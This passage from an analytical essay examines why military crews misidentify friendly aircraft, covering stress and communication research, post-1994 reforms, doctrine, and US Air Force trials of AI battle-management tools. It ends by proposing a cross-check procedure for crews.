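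This evidence is correlational. Good captains may talk more because they have time to spare, in which case teaching weaker captains to talk more would not make their crews safer. Johnson's source leaves open whether teaching specific communication skills, or making certain calls compulsory, would improve crews' awareness.

Frequent communication up the chain of command can be a sign that a team is struggling. In a simulation in which military officers defended a naval battle group against an air attack, teams with more upward communication ended with less of their force intact. Teams of officers without tactical backgrounds were less confident in their identifications and sent more messages upward. They were probably asking for help because they were having difficulty, so the messages may not have caused the losses. A commander who judges candor only by how often juniors speak could therefore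 misread a confused team.

### The Navy's program after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy studied how its crews decide under pressure through a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which tested new displays and new training. In *A Review of Potential Moderating Factors in the Stress/Performance Relationship*, Weaver, Morgan and colleagues (1991) looked for factors that might change how stress affects performance.

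In baseline tests, experienced officers worked through crowded coastal scenarios in which they had to keep the peace while watching for attack. Even they occasionally lost track of the situation, and the researchers concluded that the existing displays supported them poorly.

The prototype display that followed was meant to support two kinds of reasoning. In recognition-primed decisions, an experienced officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern and acts on it. In explanation-based reasoning, he tries to account for all the evidence and checks for anything left out. On the Vincennes, an aircraft flying from Bandar Abbas toward the ship matched the pattern of an attack that commanders had warned about. An explanation would also have had to account for the aircraft's steady climb and civilian IFF code. A display that supports only pattern matching could speed up a wrong decision in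 such a case.

Eight expert Navy teams then worked with either their current system alone or the same system with the prototype added. They exchanged significantly fewer messages with the prototype, possibly because officers could see for themselves what they would otherwise have had to ask. Fewer messages free the voice circuits, but during identification a message can also lead someone to notice a discrepancy. A crew that talks less because everyone is reading the same display has fewer chances to hear a second opinion, and if the label on that display is wrong, everyone starts from the same error.

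Alphatech, a contractor, ran the program's team training experiment, called Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training. It taught teams techniques for coordinating under stress, then tested them in high-stress and low-stress scenarios. The training significantly changed how well the teams performed. The stress level of the scenarios had no conclusive effect on performance, so the experiment shows that the training helped in general but leaves open whether it protects crews from stress.

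There were only eight teams, but they were experienced and used equipment like their own, so their results are a better guide to a warship's combat information center than those of the much larger student samples, at least for questions about displays. The results are less informative about challenges to a senior's identification. Studying those would have required scenarios in which the senior officer was wrong and a junior had the evidence to know it.

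### Whether the results carry over to combat crews

The student experiments are most useful for ruling out assumptions that commanders make without noticing. Skitka's experiment with pairs shows that a second watcher may not help, and Driskell and Salas's experiment shows that leaders under stress can still listen to others. Neither experiment can establish how often a trained controller would miss a wrong label or abandon a correct one. Months of training together might make crew members better at correcting each other, or it might teach them all to trust the same display.

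Airline crews are closer to military crews in some ways, since they are professionals with real ranks and long experience of their instruments. But a first officer sees the same instruments as the captain and would die in the same crash, so he has a strong personal reason to object. The controllers on the AWACS faced no physical danger from a wrong identification, and neither did May. When a ship's crew believe they are under attack, they expect holding fire to put them in danger, which gives a junior who doubts the target a reason to keep quiet.

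Driskell and Salas also distinguish two kinds of stress. Background stress, such as noise or the threat of tear gas in their experiment, continues however well people perform. Other stress ends if people perform well, as when a crew deals successfully with an emergency. The Patriot crew that saw a missile coming at them were under the second kind, and firing must have looked like the way to end it. Driskell and Salas tested only the first kind and said that groups might respond differently to the second.

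Group size may also matter. Driskell and Salas suggest that a leader in a small group listens to everyone because he has no other source of information, whereas a leader in a large organization can rely on a few trusted subordinates. If so, both theories of stress could be correct, each for groups of a different size. The two F-15 pilots would behave like the pairs in the experiment, while a cruiser captain, with dozens of people reporting to him, would listen mainly to the one or two beside him. Rogers did rely on the officer next to him for the air picture, although the gunfight gave him an obvious reason to.

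Researchers could directly test why junior crew members stay silent by putting working crews in a simulator. They would give the senior member a wrong identification, give one junior the evidence against it, and record what that junior believed before anyone spoke. Varying the senior's rank and the size of the crew would then show how often juniors stay silent because of the senior's authority and how often because they never formed a different view.

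## Exercises, field trials and surveys of officers

Armed forces regularly put working crews into simulated battles. The organizers know which aircraft were friendly, so they can score every identification and count the correct ones as well as the mistakes, which is not possible with accident reports. The All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team (ASCIET) and its successor, the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team (JCIET), held such exercises for the US services, and the Bold Quest series also involves allied forces.

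### Rates and their denominators

An exercise's misidentification rate is useful only if the reader knows its denominator. If crews shoot at 90 percent of enemy aircraft and 2 percent of friendly ones, then in an exercise with 100 of each they would attack 90 enemy aircraft and two friendly ones, so about 2 percent of their targets would be friendly. In an operation with 950 friendly aircraft and 50 enemy ones, the same crews would attack 19 friendly aircraft and 45 enemy ones, so about 30 percent of their targets would be friendly. The share of friendly aircraft that crews attack carries over from the exercise to the operation, provided friendly aircraft are equally hard to recognize in both.

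Small exercises also miss rare errors. If crews met 200 friendly aircraft and attacked none, their true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 150 mistaken attacks in 10,000 encounters. Crews in an exercise also know that nobody will die if they fire by mistake or hold fire too long, so they may be more careless or more patient than in combat.

Writers on friendly fire often quote casualty figures from the 1991 Gulf War instead of such rates. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) puts the war's 35 friendly-fire deaths at 24 percent of US combat deaths, compared with at least 10 percent of losses in the few earlier conflicts with good data. These shares depend heavily on how many people the enemy killed. If other causes had killed 1,000 Americans in combat instead of 113, the same 35 deaths would have been about 3 percent of the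 total, with no change in the mistakes US forces made.

DVIDS gives a lower figure for the same war, about 17 percent, because it counts the wounded as well as the dead. Neither figure includes the nine British soldiers killed when US A-10 aircraft destroyed their armored vehicles, an attack that *Who Goes There* mentions separately. Pete Glikerdas, acting chief of a US combat identification office, told Stars and Stripes (2003) that the largest share of friendly fire had historically occurred between ground forces.

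The casualty figures give almost no indication of how well AWACS crews identified aircraft in 1991. Even a complete list of shootdowns would omit the wrong labels that pilots caught before firing, which are also identification errors. Measuring the crews' accuracy would require the number of contacts they labeled, the number they labeled wrongly and the number of wrong labels that someone else corrected. The number corrected would also show how often a second person works as a check. The choice of denominator also matters for Patriot in 2003, because its friendly-fire shootdowns were rare per sortie but common per engagement.

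### Battle managers and AI planning tools

The US Air Force has recently tested AI tools with air battle managers, the officers who direct fighters from an AWACS or a ground station. It calls the trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them at its battle lab in Las Vegas. In each two-week trial, software companies and a military coding team build tools alongside the people who will use them.

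The first trial, in April 2025, involved US and Canadian battle managers and dealt with a function called "Perceive Actionable Entity." Joint Base San Antonio describes this as determining which actions, from attack to rescue to resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable toward an object. To do this, the tool has to start from some idea of what the object is.

| Trial | Task | People without AI | AI tools, or people using them |
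|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to a known target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up a full course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans usable | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans usable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Choose an action, match a weapon and plan the mission | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes, by one officer's estimate | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by the same officer's estimate |

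#### Fast plans that would not work

In DASH 2, teams without AI competed against teams that used it. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the office that leads the trials, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took eight seconds and the people took 16 minutes. That makes the software 120 times faster, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it was about 400 times faster. The two figures agree if the larger one is per plan, since the software produced 10 plans at 0.8 seconds each and the people produced three at 320 seconds each.

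Claude added that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." For example, he said, a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for clouds that would block its view. He expected that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The eight seconds don't include that checking. If an officer spent one minute on each of the ten plans, the crew would need about ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes without AI.

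The official release was more favorable. According to Air University, the software was as accurate as people, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. This does not contradict Claude, because people also produce plans that would fail. But no crew could check that many solutions. At ten seconds each, one officer would need almost 17 hours to check 6,000.

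#### The best tool against people in an unfamiliar job

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), written for the 505th Command and Control Wing, reports that operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven software teams in DASH 3. People took around 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and evaluators judged 48 percent of their plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent for the best tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, called the tools "up to 90% faster," although a drop from 19 minutes to under one is about 95 percent.

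Henley compares software with people, so the results cannot show how well a crew performs when it uses the software. The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure covers all the people's plans. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, giving them about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and one hour to solve problems that included protecting a drifting warship and investigating an unusual electronic signal. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what the operators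 normally use. The company with the best tool reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance so that its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a unit can carry out.

The higher success rate in DASH 3 does not show that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund said weather was not a main focus.

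The people's 48 percent score also raises the question of who would check the machine. Suppose an operator can tell a good plan from a bad one 70 percent of the time. Out of 100 plans from a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, the operator would reject about 29 good plans and approve about one of the three bad ones. A reviewer might do better, since finding a flaw can be easier than writing a plan, but the published results do not measure how well people review plans.

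#### How close the trials come to identification

In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools from the first three DASH trials in a larger experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) defines the first step as recommending what actions crews can take against a target. But Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the tools analyzed incoming information "to identify and categorize potential entities." If his description is accurate, this is the closest any of these trials comes to combat identification. The published accounts give no misidentification rate for the tools, and Ohlund said the analysis was still under way.

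The only figure for speed came from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said his team could do five or six taskings with the tool in the time one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week of practice, so the tool may not account for all of the gain. He gave no figure for errors.

When tools are linked in sequence, an early mistake can carry through to later steps. If each of three tools is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 86 percent of the time. If the first tool wrongly labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the other two may still match a suitable weapon to it and plan the attack competently, without adding any evidence about whose aircraft it is.

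A high score for planning is little evidence of accurate identification, because evaluators in a planning trial ask whether a plan would achieve its aim against the stated target. In 1994, two American helicopters over northern Iraq were mistaken for Iraqi Hinds. A sound plan to intercept them as Hinds could have earned full marks in such a trial.

The Air Force announced a further DASH trial in September 2026. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a Space Force officer led the crew, the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement, and software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. The headline figures from DASH 3 lacked this comparison, but the announcement of the new trial gives no results for speed or errors. The wing's public affairs office wrote these accounts, and the favorable comments they quote from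 participants are testimonials rather than measurements.

### What officers say they trust

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen of the 964th Airborne Air Control Squadron, an AWACS unit, began DASH 3 as a skeptic. She said that finding some of the software's plans to be "about 80% solutions" increased her trust. Surveys can show whether other officers form similar judgments and what affects those judgments.

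In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and he oversampled majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate several invented cases. The researcher combines the features of these cases at random in order to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

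Each officer rated nine cases in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The cases varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and the number of soldiers it saved. Officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

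Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. Officers also gave higher ratings to intelligence collection than to strikes, and to technology under international or US regulation than to unregulated technology. Ratings did not differ reliably by whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or by which other countries had it.

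Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on the officers' stated trust. The highest toll lowered trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter steps, compared with the lowest. Precision and autonomy each changed it by less than half a step. But the officers knew the death toll when they rated the technology, and no crew can know it before firing. The features that a crew could know in advance had modest effects.

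One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems that have no human to hold accountable. Even if an aid correctly labels 95 percent of hostile contacts and 95 percent of the others, half of its hostile labels will be wrong when only 5 percent of contacts are hostile.

Lushenko concedes that his survey did not reproduce stresses such as lack of sleep and anxiety, that some combinations of features were unrealistic, and that ratings taken once cannot show how trust changes. He repeated one case to check consistency, and the answers agreed 87 percent of the time. He presents the findings as about strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology that Army forces used in battle, so the results may apply at least as well to lower-level decisions.

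Lushenko and Sparrow studied cadets' attitudes in 2024. Kahn and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but have "a conservative understanding" of its appropriate use and oversight. Lushenko cites the cadet study as evidence that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. War college officers, who have decades more experience than the cadets, share this caution, which suggests that it is not just a habit of senior officers.

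### Does stated trust predict behavior?

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but he measured it with a rating, and his respondents did not use any technology. He had already found a gap between officers' attitudes, warning in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve of technologies they do not trust. If trust does not determine whether officers approve of a system, it is an uncertain guide to whether they would believe the system's identification of an aircraft.

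The experiments that measured behavior mostly suggest that people's stated views of automation are a poor guide to how they use it. In the West Point aircraft-identification experiment, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. In another experiment, pilots shut down an engine because of an engine-fire message, then said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. But in Skitka's experiment, students who thought the automated monitor failed more often made fewer errors, so opinions about a particular system may predict behavior better than opinions about AI in general.

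People do sometimes act on their distrust of AI. The War Zone reports that in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The article also reports that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel used AI in their jobs, but this is weaker evidence of distrust, because many of the others may have had no suitable tool.

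Orders can also lead officers to use AI they do not trust. Lushenko notes that officers may have no choice about adopting AI if policymakers and senior commanders direct it, and that leaders set norms that shape what their subordinates do. His respondents gave their ratings anonymously, and none had a commander waiting for an answer. An officer who rates an aid poorly in a survey may still act on its label when his superior has already accepted it.

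## What the reviews recommended and what doctrine requires

On April 15, 1994, the day after F-15 pilots shot down two Black Hawks over Iraq, commanders began changing how the operation worked. According to GAO, they immediately restricted the procedures for engaging Iraqi helicopters, put Black Hawk flight times on the daily schedule and defined the AWACS crew's coordinating duties more closely. They also gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, painted white stripes on the rotor blades and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's encrypted IFF had worked before it entered the no-fly zone.

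Each measure implies a prediction that crews will make fewer mistaken shots once it is in place. Larger reviews followed and added hundreds more.

| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 31 to June 8, 1994 | Air Force and Army assessment team | More than 40 recommendations |
| September 14, 1994 | Air Combat Command "Tiger Team" | About 140 recommendations on 90 issues |
| September 30, 1994 | Air Force special task force | Retrain and recertify all AWACS crews, and reduce their time away from base |
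| October 14 to 22, 1995 | Second assessment team | 166 further recommendations |

Most of the Tiger Team's recommendations were complete or under way by the day its report came out. This shows that the Air Force acted quickly, but not whether crews got better at identifying aircraft. GAO did not judge whether the corrective actions were appropriate. The 166 recommendations made in October 1995 could mean that the earlier measures had left a lot undone, or that any team that examines an operation for a week will find something to improve. Both assessments are classified.

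The absence of another shootdown would have been weak evidence that safety had improved. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours in about 1,000 days before the first one. If the true rate was one shootdown per 50,000 hours and nothing improved, there would still be a 37 percent chance of no shootdown in the next 50,000 hours. That chance would fall to 5 percent only over about 150,000 hours, which would take more than eight years at the same pace. Reviewers can learn more from what happens every day, such as how often crews know which friendly aircraft are nearby or catch errors that an instructor has planted.

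### Information shared before the flight

Putting helicopter times on the schedule is the best supported of the 1994 measures, because the F-16 pilots already had those times and the F-15 pilots did not.

The measure takes almost no time during an intercept, but it depends on accurate times, and the helicopters' plans were uncertain. If a helicopter takes off two hours late, a printed time gives a fighter pilot reason to think it is somewhere else. The new radios matter because they let a helicopter crew correct an outdated schedule by speaking to the fighters.

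The Gettysburg crew lacked the same kind of information 30 years later. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and that people across its watch team did not understand when the strike would happen or "the departure and return to force plan." The plan existed, just as the Kunduz hospital's coordinates existed in the no-strike database. It is easy to record that a plan was sent, but asking the missile operators when the next friendly aircraft is due back would be a better test of whether they understand it.

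The spoken IFF check before entry reduces the number of silent friendly aircraft, but it also makes silence stronger evidence of an enemy. Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that 950 of 1,000 contacts are friendly and 50 are hostile, and that the check cuts the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply from one in ten to one in a hundred. About 10 friendly aircraft would then be silent instead of 95, but the chance that a silent contact is hostile would rise from 34 to 84 percent. A friendly aircraft whose transponder fails after the check, or that flies behind a ridge, would therefore be in more danger than before. The check is an improvement only if crews still look at silent aircraft as carefully as they used to.

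### Second identifications

None of the measures GAO describes would have stopped a wingman from echoing his lead. Adding people is a more common remedy. From advanced training through deployment, the US Navy puts an air warfare officer aboard the ship that directs a strike group's air defense. Kowalcyk and Rogers write in *Enhancing Naval Combat Readiness* that these officers are air battle managers from the E-2 Hawkeye radar aircraft who typically have more than ten years' experience in it.

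Such an officer knows how a carrier's aircraft fly home, which cruiser sailors may not, so he should make some of his errors for different reasons. But he reads the same displays, so if the ship's IFF isn't showing friendly replies, he will also see an "unknown" unless he asks the carrier or the radar aircraft. Press accounts of the Gettysburg investigation do not mention whether such an officer was on watch.

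There is no good evidence that an extra watcher helps by itself. In Skitka's research, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. A second identification takes time even when it only repeats the first, and if it is independent, crews also let some real enemies through.

Software is reducing the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using targeting software called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people, where the 2003 cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff had jobs other than independently checking targets. Still, one of them might have recognized a wrong target, and comparing the two groups' output does not show how often that happened.

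### The visual pass

The 1994 measures changed what pilots could see and what they had learned to recognize. White stripes on the rotor blades help a pilot who looks down on a helicopter, as both F-15 pilots did, but flags on the belly do not. Pilots can misread stripes, as they misread the orange panels on British vehicles in 2003. They can rely on a marking only if they know that friendly aircraft carry it and enemies do not.

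Fighter units had used 35-millimeter slides and video to learn to recognize aircraft. Air Combat Command first replaced these with computer-based material, which its commander admitted did not fully meet the need. In January 1996, it distributed a program that could show aircraft in three dimensions from many angles, against different backgrounds, in every configuration and paint scheme. The program addressed the right weakness, since the F-15 pilots had not known to expect fuel tanks on a Black Hawk.

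A test before and after the training could easily have measured the program's effect by showing pilots Black Hawks with fuel tanks and Hinds with weapons for three seconds each. GAO reports that units received the program but gives no scores. The training takes some hours on the ground and does not delay an intercept.

The F-15 pilots had only a brief view, which a longer look or a second pass would have addressed. The restricted procedures for engaging helicopters may have required one, but GAO does not describe them. A second pass adds little risk when the target is a slow helicopter flying away from anything it could harm. It is riskier near ground fire or against an armed fighter, so a fixed number of passes makes sense only for a particular mission.

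### Words for confirming and doubting

Several of these crews received a reply that did not answer the question. May said "Tally two," the Kunduz navigator said "Copy," and Rogers raised his hand. Under a simple rule, an acknowledgment would not count as an answer. The person replying would have to name the type of aircraft or say "unable," and the crew would have to tell anyone who had raised a doubt what it was going to do about it.

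The services already publish standard procedures for what crews say. The joint tactics office formerly called the ALSA Center sets communications procedures for controlling aircraft, including air-to-air communication (ALSSA, 2024). The Navy also has a code word, "Bittersweet," for possible friendly fire. According to Air Force Times, by the time the Truman's commanders saw the danger, it was too late to make that call and avert the shootdown.

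A "Bittersweet" call might still have helped the second and third jets. But the plain radio call to stop shooting was at least as clear as any code word, and no prompt order to cease fire followed. A warning works quickly only if the crew has agreed beforehand on what it triggers. For example, any "Bittersweet" call could stop all launches until a named officer cancels it.

That rule would have a drawback during a real attack. A subsonic cruise missile covers about five nautical miles in 30 seconds, so a ship could lose one of its few chances to shoot because of a mistaken call. The Navy could measure this in a simulator by timing how long crews take to hold fire after the call and counting how many incoming missiles they then miss. The evidence for prescribed wording is otherwise thin, since Johnson's review left open whether making particular calls compulsory would help.

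### The authority to stop a shot

Before the Black Hawk shootdown, the commander of the operation's air component also commanded two wings, so his director of operations in effect ran the component. Afterwards, the task force assigned one Air Force colonel solely to command it. An F-15 pilot also finally joined the task force staff, which the assistant director of operations told GAO had "paid big dividends." This is one official's opinion, but he had dealt with the F-15 pilots before and after the change.

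These changes make it clearer who is in charge on an ordinary day. Stopping a shot also takes time, and on April 14 only two minutes passed between the identification and the first missile.

The Patriot units provide the clearest test of such a measure among these cases. Keeping launchers on standby added a human step before each launch, but it did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown because the officer responsible for that step did not know it was a check. A later rule required Air Force approval for every shot. It might have prevented both shootdowns, though in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight.

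Crews can sometimes stop an attack after firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, on close air support, added a discussion of post-launch aborts when it replaced the July 2009 edition. Army investigators thought the Patriot director in the F/A-18 shootdown could have aborted after launch. An abort has a downside only if the target was an enemy, in which case the crew has wasted a missile and several seconds.

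### Training and time together

The Air Force recertified every AWACS crew by October 13, 1994, two weeks after the special task force reported, and applied the same process to crews deploying anywhere. The task force also wanted crews to spend no more than 120 days a year deployed. The average fell from 166 days in January 1995 to 135 by July.

Air Combat Command also added crews, from 28 at the time of the shootdown to 40 by August 1996. If 28 crews had each been working 166 days, 40 crews could have done the same work in about 116 days each. Adding crews is a more lasting reform than a one-time course because it leaves them time to train every year, but it costs more. Nobody published figures on whether rested crews identified aircraft better.

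Money and ships also limited the Gettysburg's training. The Aviationist reports that the Navy planned ten days at sea for the strike group to train together, but cut them to two because the US East Coast was short of oilers, the ships that refuel other ships. The training requirement was sound, but the Navy lacked the means to meet it. Since the shootdown, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives under its surface warfare development center, an official told TWZ. The number of initiatives is evidence of effort, as the 140 recommendations of 1994 were.

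An earlier Navy reform gives some idea of how long such corrections last. In 2017, two destroyers collided with other vessels, and 17 sailors died. Investigators found exhausted and poorly trained crews, and the Navy promised to fix this. In February 2025, the carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship, and investigators compared the accident with those of 2017, according to Breaking Defense. A senior official said the Navy had learned from the earlier collisions but had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea. One collision in eight years cannot show that the reforms failed, but the comparison is a reason to check such measures again years later, when the ships have new crews.

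Lecturing crews about automation has limited value, since the students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong instructions after learning about the typical errors. Practicing on ambiguous cases, as Hawley proposes, may work better because operators get feedback on their own mistakes, but it takes more time.

### Displays that show how reliable an instrument is

The Gettysburg investigation found an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the data link were working. The IFF fault was not confined to cruisers, and more than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so other crews may also have misread missing replies. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

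U.S. Fleet Forces Command did not name software among the three contributing causes in its summary. The repairs are still worthwhile, because a ship whose IFF works is less likely to need an alert sailor to catch a misidentification. But repairs also give crews more reason to trust the display, which will make the next fault harder to notice.

A status indicator would address the false belief more directly. When the system stops matching IFF replies to tracks, the screen could mark affected contacts "IFF unreliable" instead of "unknown." The experiment by Neyedli and colleagues supports putting the warning in the contact's label rather than elsewhere on the screen.

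Engineers can warn crews only of IFF faults that the system can detect. A ship could test its IFF by regularly interrogating a friendly aircraft whose position it knows, which takes an operator a few seconds. If warnings appear too often, crews will learn to ignore IFF when it is working, and they may then hesitate over a real attacker.

### What published doctrine requires

US joint doctrine defines combat identification as achieving an accurate characterization of detected objects that is sufficient to support a decision to engage. A new edition of Joint Publication 3-01, the main publication on air threats, came out on April 6, 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes one change to the definition, from "attaining" to "achieving." The definition does not set a number for "sufficient," so although no single number would suit every mission,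 crews cannot learn from the definition alone how sure they have to be.

Earlier editions made larger changes. One from the Joint Chiefs of Staff added a long discussion of how crews identify tracks and who has the authority to identify them, commit fighters and engage. That division of authority is the part of joint doctrine most relevant to the 1994 confusion over the Airborne Command Element's powers. U.S. Air Force counterair doctrine describes the joint publication as "broad guidance," so crews must look for details in tactical manuals and the orders for each operation.

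Some of those details are secret. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023) covers the identification of aircraft and other air threats, and ALSSA keeps some of its appendices on a classified network. The secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew the exact criteria could imitate a friendly aircraft, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the criteria would have saved the Tornado.

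Written procedures can also fail to change equipment in time. In November 2001, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior US officers, told the services to strengthen their use of Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode. The ALSA Center approved the resulting manual in December 2002. The invasion of Iraq began three months later, and Mode IV performed as badly there as it had in earlier exercises. Three months was too short to test the manual fairly, but the problem was old.

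For attacks on ground targets, controllers normally give crews a nine-line briefing. Line 5 describes the target, line 6 gives its location and line 8 gives the position of friendly troops. The Joint Chiefs replaced the 2009 edition of their close air support publication with one that added procedures for giving several targets in line 6 and more options for updating crews on the situation, and they have since revised that edition. Because the format separates the description from the location, a careful crew can notice when the two conflict. The Kunduz crew noticed the conflict but chose the description. Requiring the controller to resolve such a conflict before anyone fires would delay an attack by a minute or two, and the gunship had circled the hospital for 68 minutes.

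Doctrine on speaking up is less specific. The Navy teaches forceful backup as one of its watchstanding principles, along with the "questioning attitude" that Vice Admiral Wikoff mentioned when he endorsed the Gettysburg report. The Air Force requires crew resource management training for its aircrews. Under both policies, juniors should challenge a senior. Katz's experiments suggest that this is not enough, because seniors may resent the challenge. It is also hard for an investigator to establish a breach of either policy, since a sailor who had no doubts did not break it by staying silent.

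### Texts that name automation bias

The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not specify how much time or how many sources of information that judgment requires. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the firing decision themselves, but their judgment added little protection because they had so little information.

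A newer US handbook on defense against drones draws a similar line. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, the handbook treats automation as routine, repetitive work and limits autonomy by rules of engagement, the risk to civilians and legal accountability. Autonomy is expected to have more latitude in combat than in defending US territory. But classifying radar tracks is the kind of repetitive work that commanders automate first. If the software misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a drone, the error occurs before anyone reaches the decisions where the handbook limits autonomy.

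The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use or approve military AI and autonomous systems to understand the systems' limits well enough to judge when to rely on them and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias." A United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons went further in its provisional text of May 2025, calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias as much as possible.

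Kahn and colleagues quote passages from both texts that mention only excessive reliance, and point out that rejecting a correct output can do equal harm. A state that followed these passages literally could train its crews to distrust their instruments, which would not have helped the Vincennes crew. "Detect" is the more useful word in the UN text, because a military can detect the bias only by measuring how often its operators accept wrong labels, which would require testing them with wrong labels.

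### A cross-check that a crew could follow

The following sequence combines several of these measures for two fighters patrolling a zone where few aircraft are hostile and no one is under attack.

1. Before the fighters enter, the controller reads out the friendly flights expected in the zone and any instrument known to be unreliable. The flight lead repeats them.
2. When the lead reports an unknown contact, the controller says what his own radar and IFF show there. He then names every friendly flight that could be in the area, even if he has lost track of it.
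3. Each pilot reports his IFF attempts by mode and result, including a reply that lasted only a second.
4. The wingman looks at the aircraft and speaks before the lead names a type. He gives a type and the feature that identifies it, or says "unable."
5. The lead gives his own identification, says what he intends to do and asks for a decision from the officer who can stop him.
6. The officer repeats the position, checks it against the friendly flights, and answers "cleared" or "hold." Silence means hold.

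Suppose the crew needs to be 90 percent sure that a contact is hostile before firing, and the invented figures from the earlier example apply. The contact gives no IFF reply, so the chance that it is hostile is 34 percent. The wingman says "unable," which leaves the chance at 34 percent. The lead calls it a Hind, which raises the chance to 82 percent, still below 90, so they hold fire. The officer then finds that two friendly helicopters were bound for that valley, which lowers the chance to about 31 percent. The obvious next step is to call the helicopters on their own frequency.

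The wingman speaks first so that he cannot echo the lead. The officer starts looking for friendly flights at the first report. In 1994, that report came eight minutes before the shot. The main drawback is that an enemy may escape while the pilots wait or if their radios fail. That is acceptable on a policing mission, but the rule about silence would be dangerous in a war against capable fighters.

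A warship needs a shorter version. Two operators each read the altitude and IFF from their own consoles, without repeating the contact's label. A third asks the carrier which friendly aircraft are still airborne. The captain decides beforehand the range at which checking must end. An aircraft flying at 380 knots covers more than six nautical miles a minute, so a two-minute check has to begin nearly 13 miles farther out. Rogers decided to fire when the airliner was about 12 miles from the Vincennes, so the check would have had to begin when it was about 25 miles away.

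Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. A squadron or ship could do so in a simulator, with half its crews following the sequence and the other half following their usual procedures. The scenarios would mix attackers with friendly aircraft whose transponders are faulty. The test would need to count both the friendly aircraft each group shot down and the attackers it let through.
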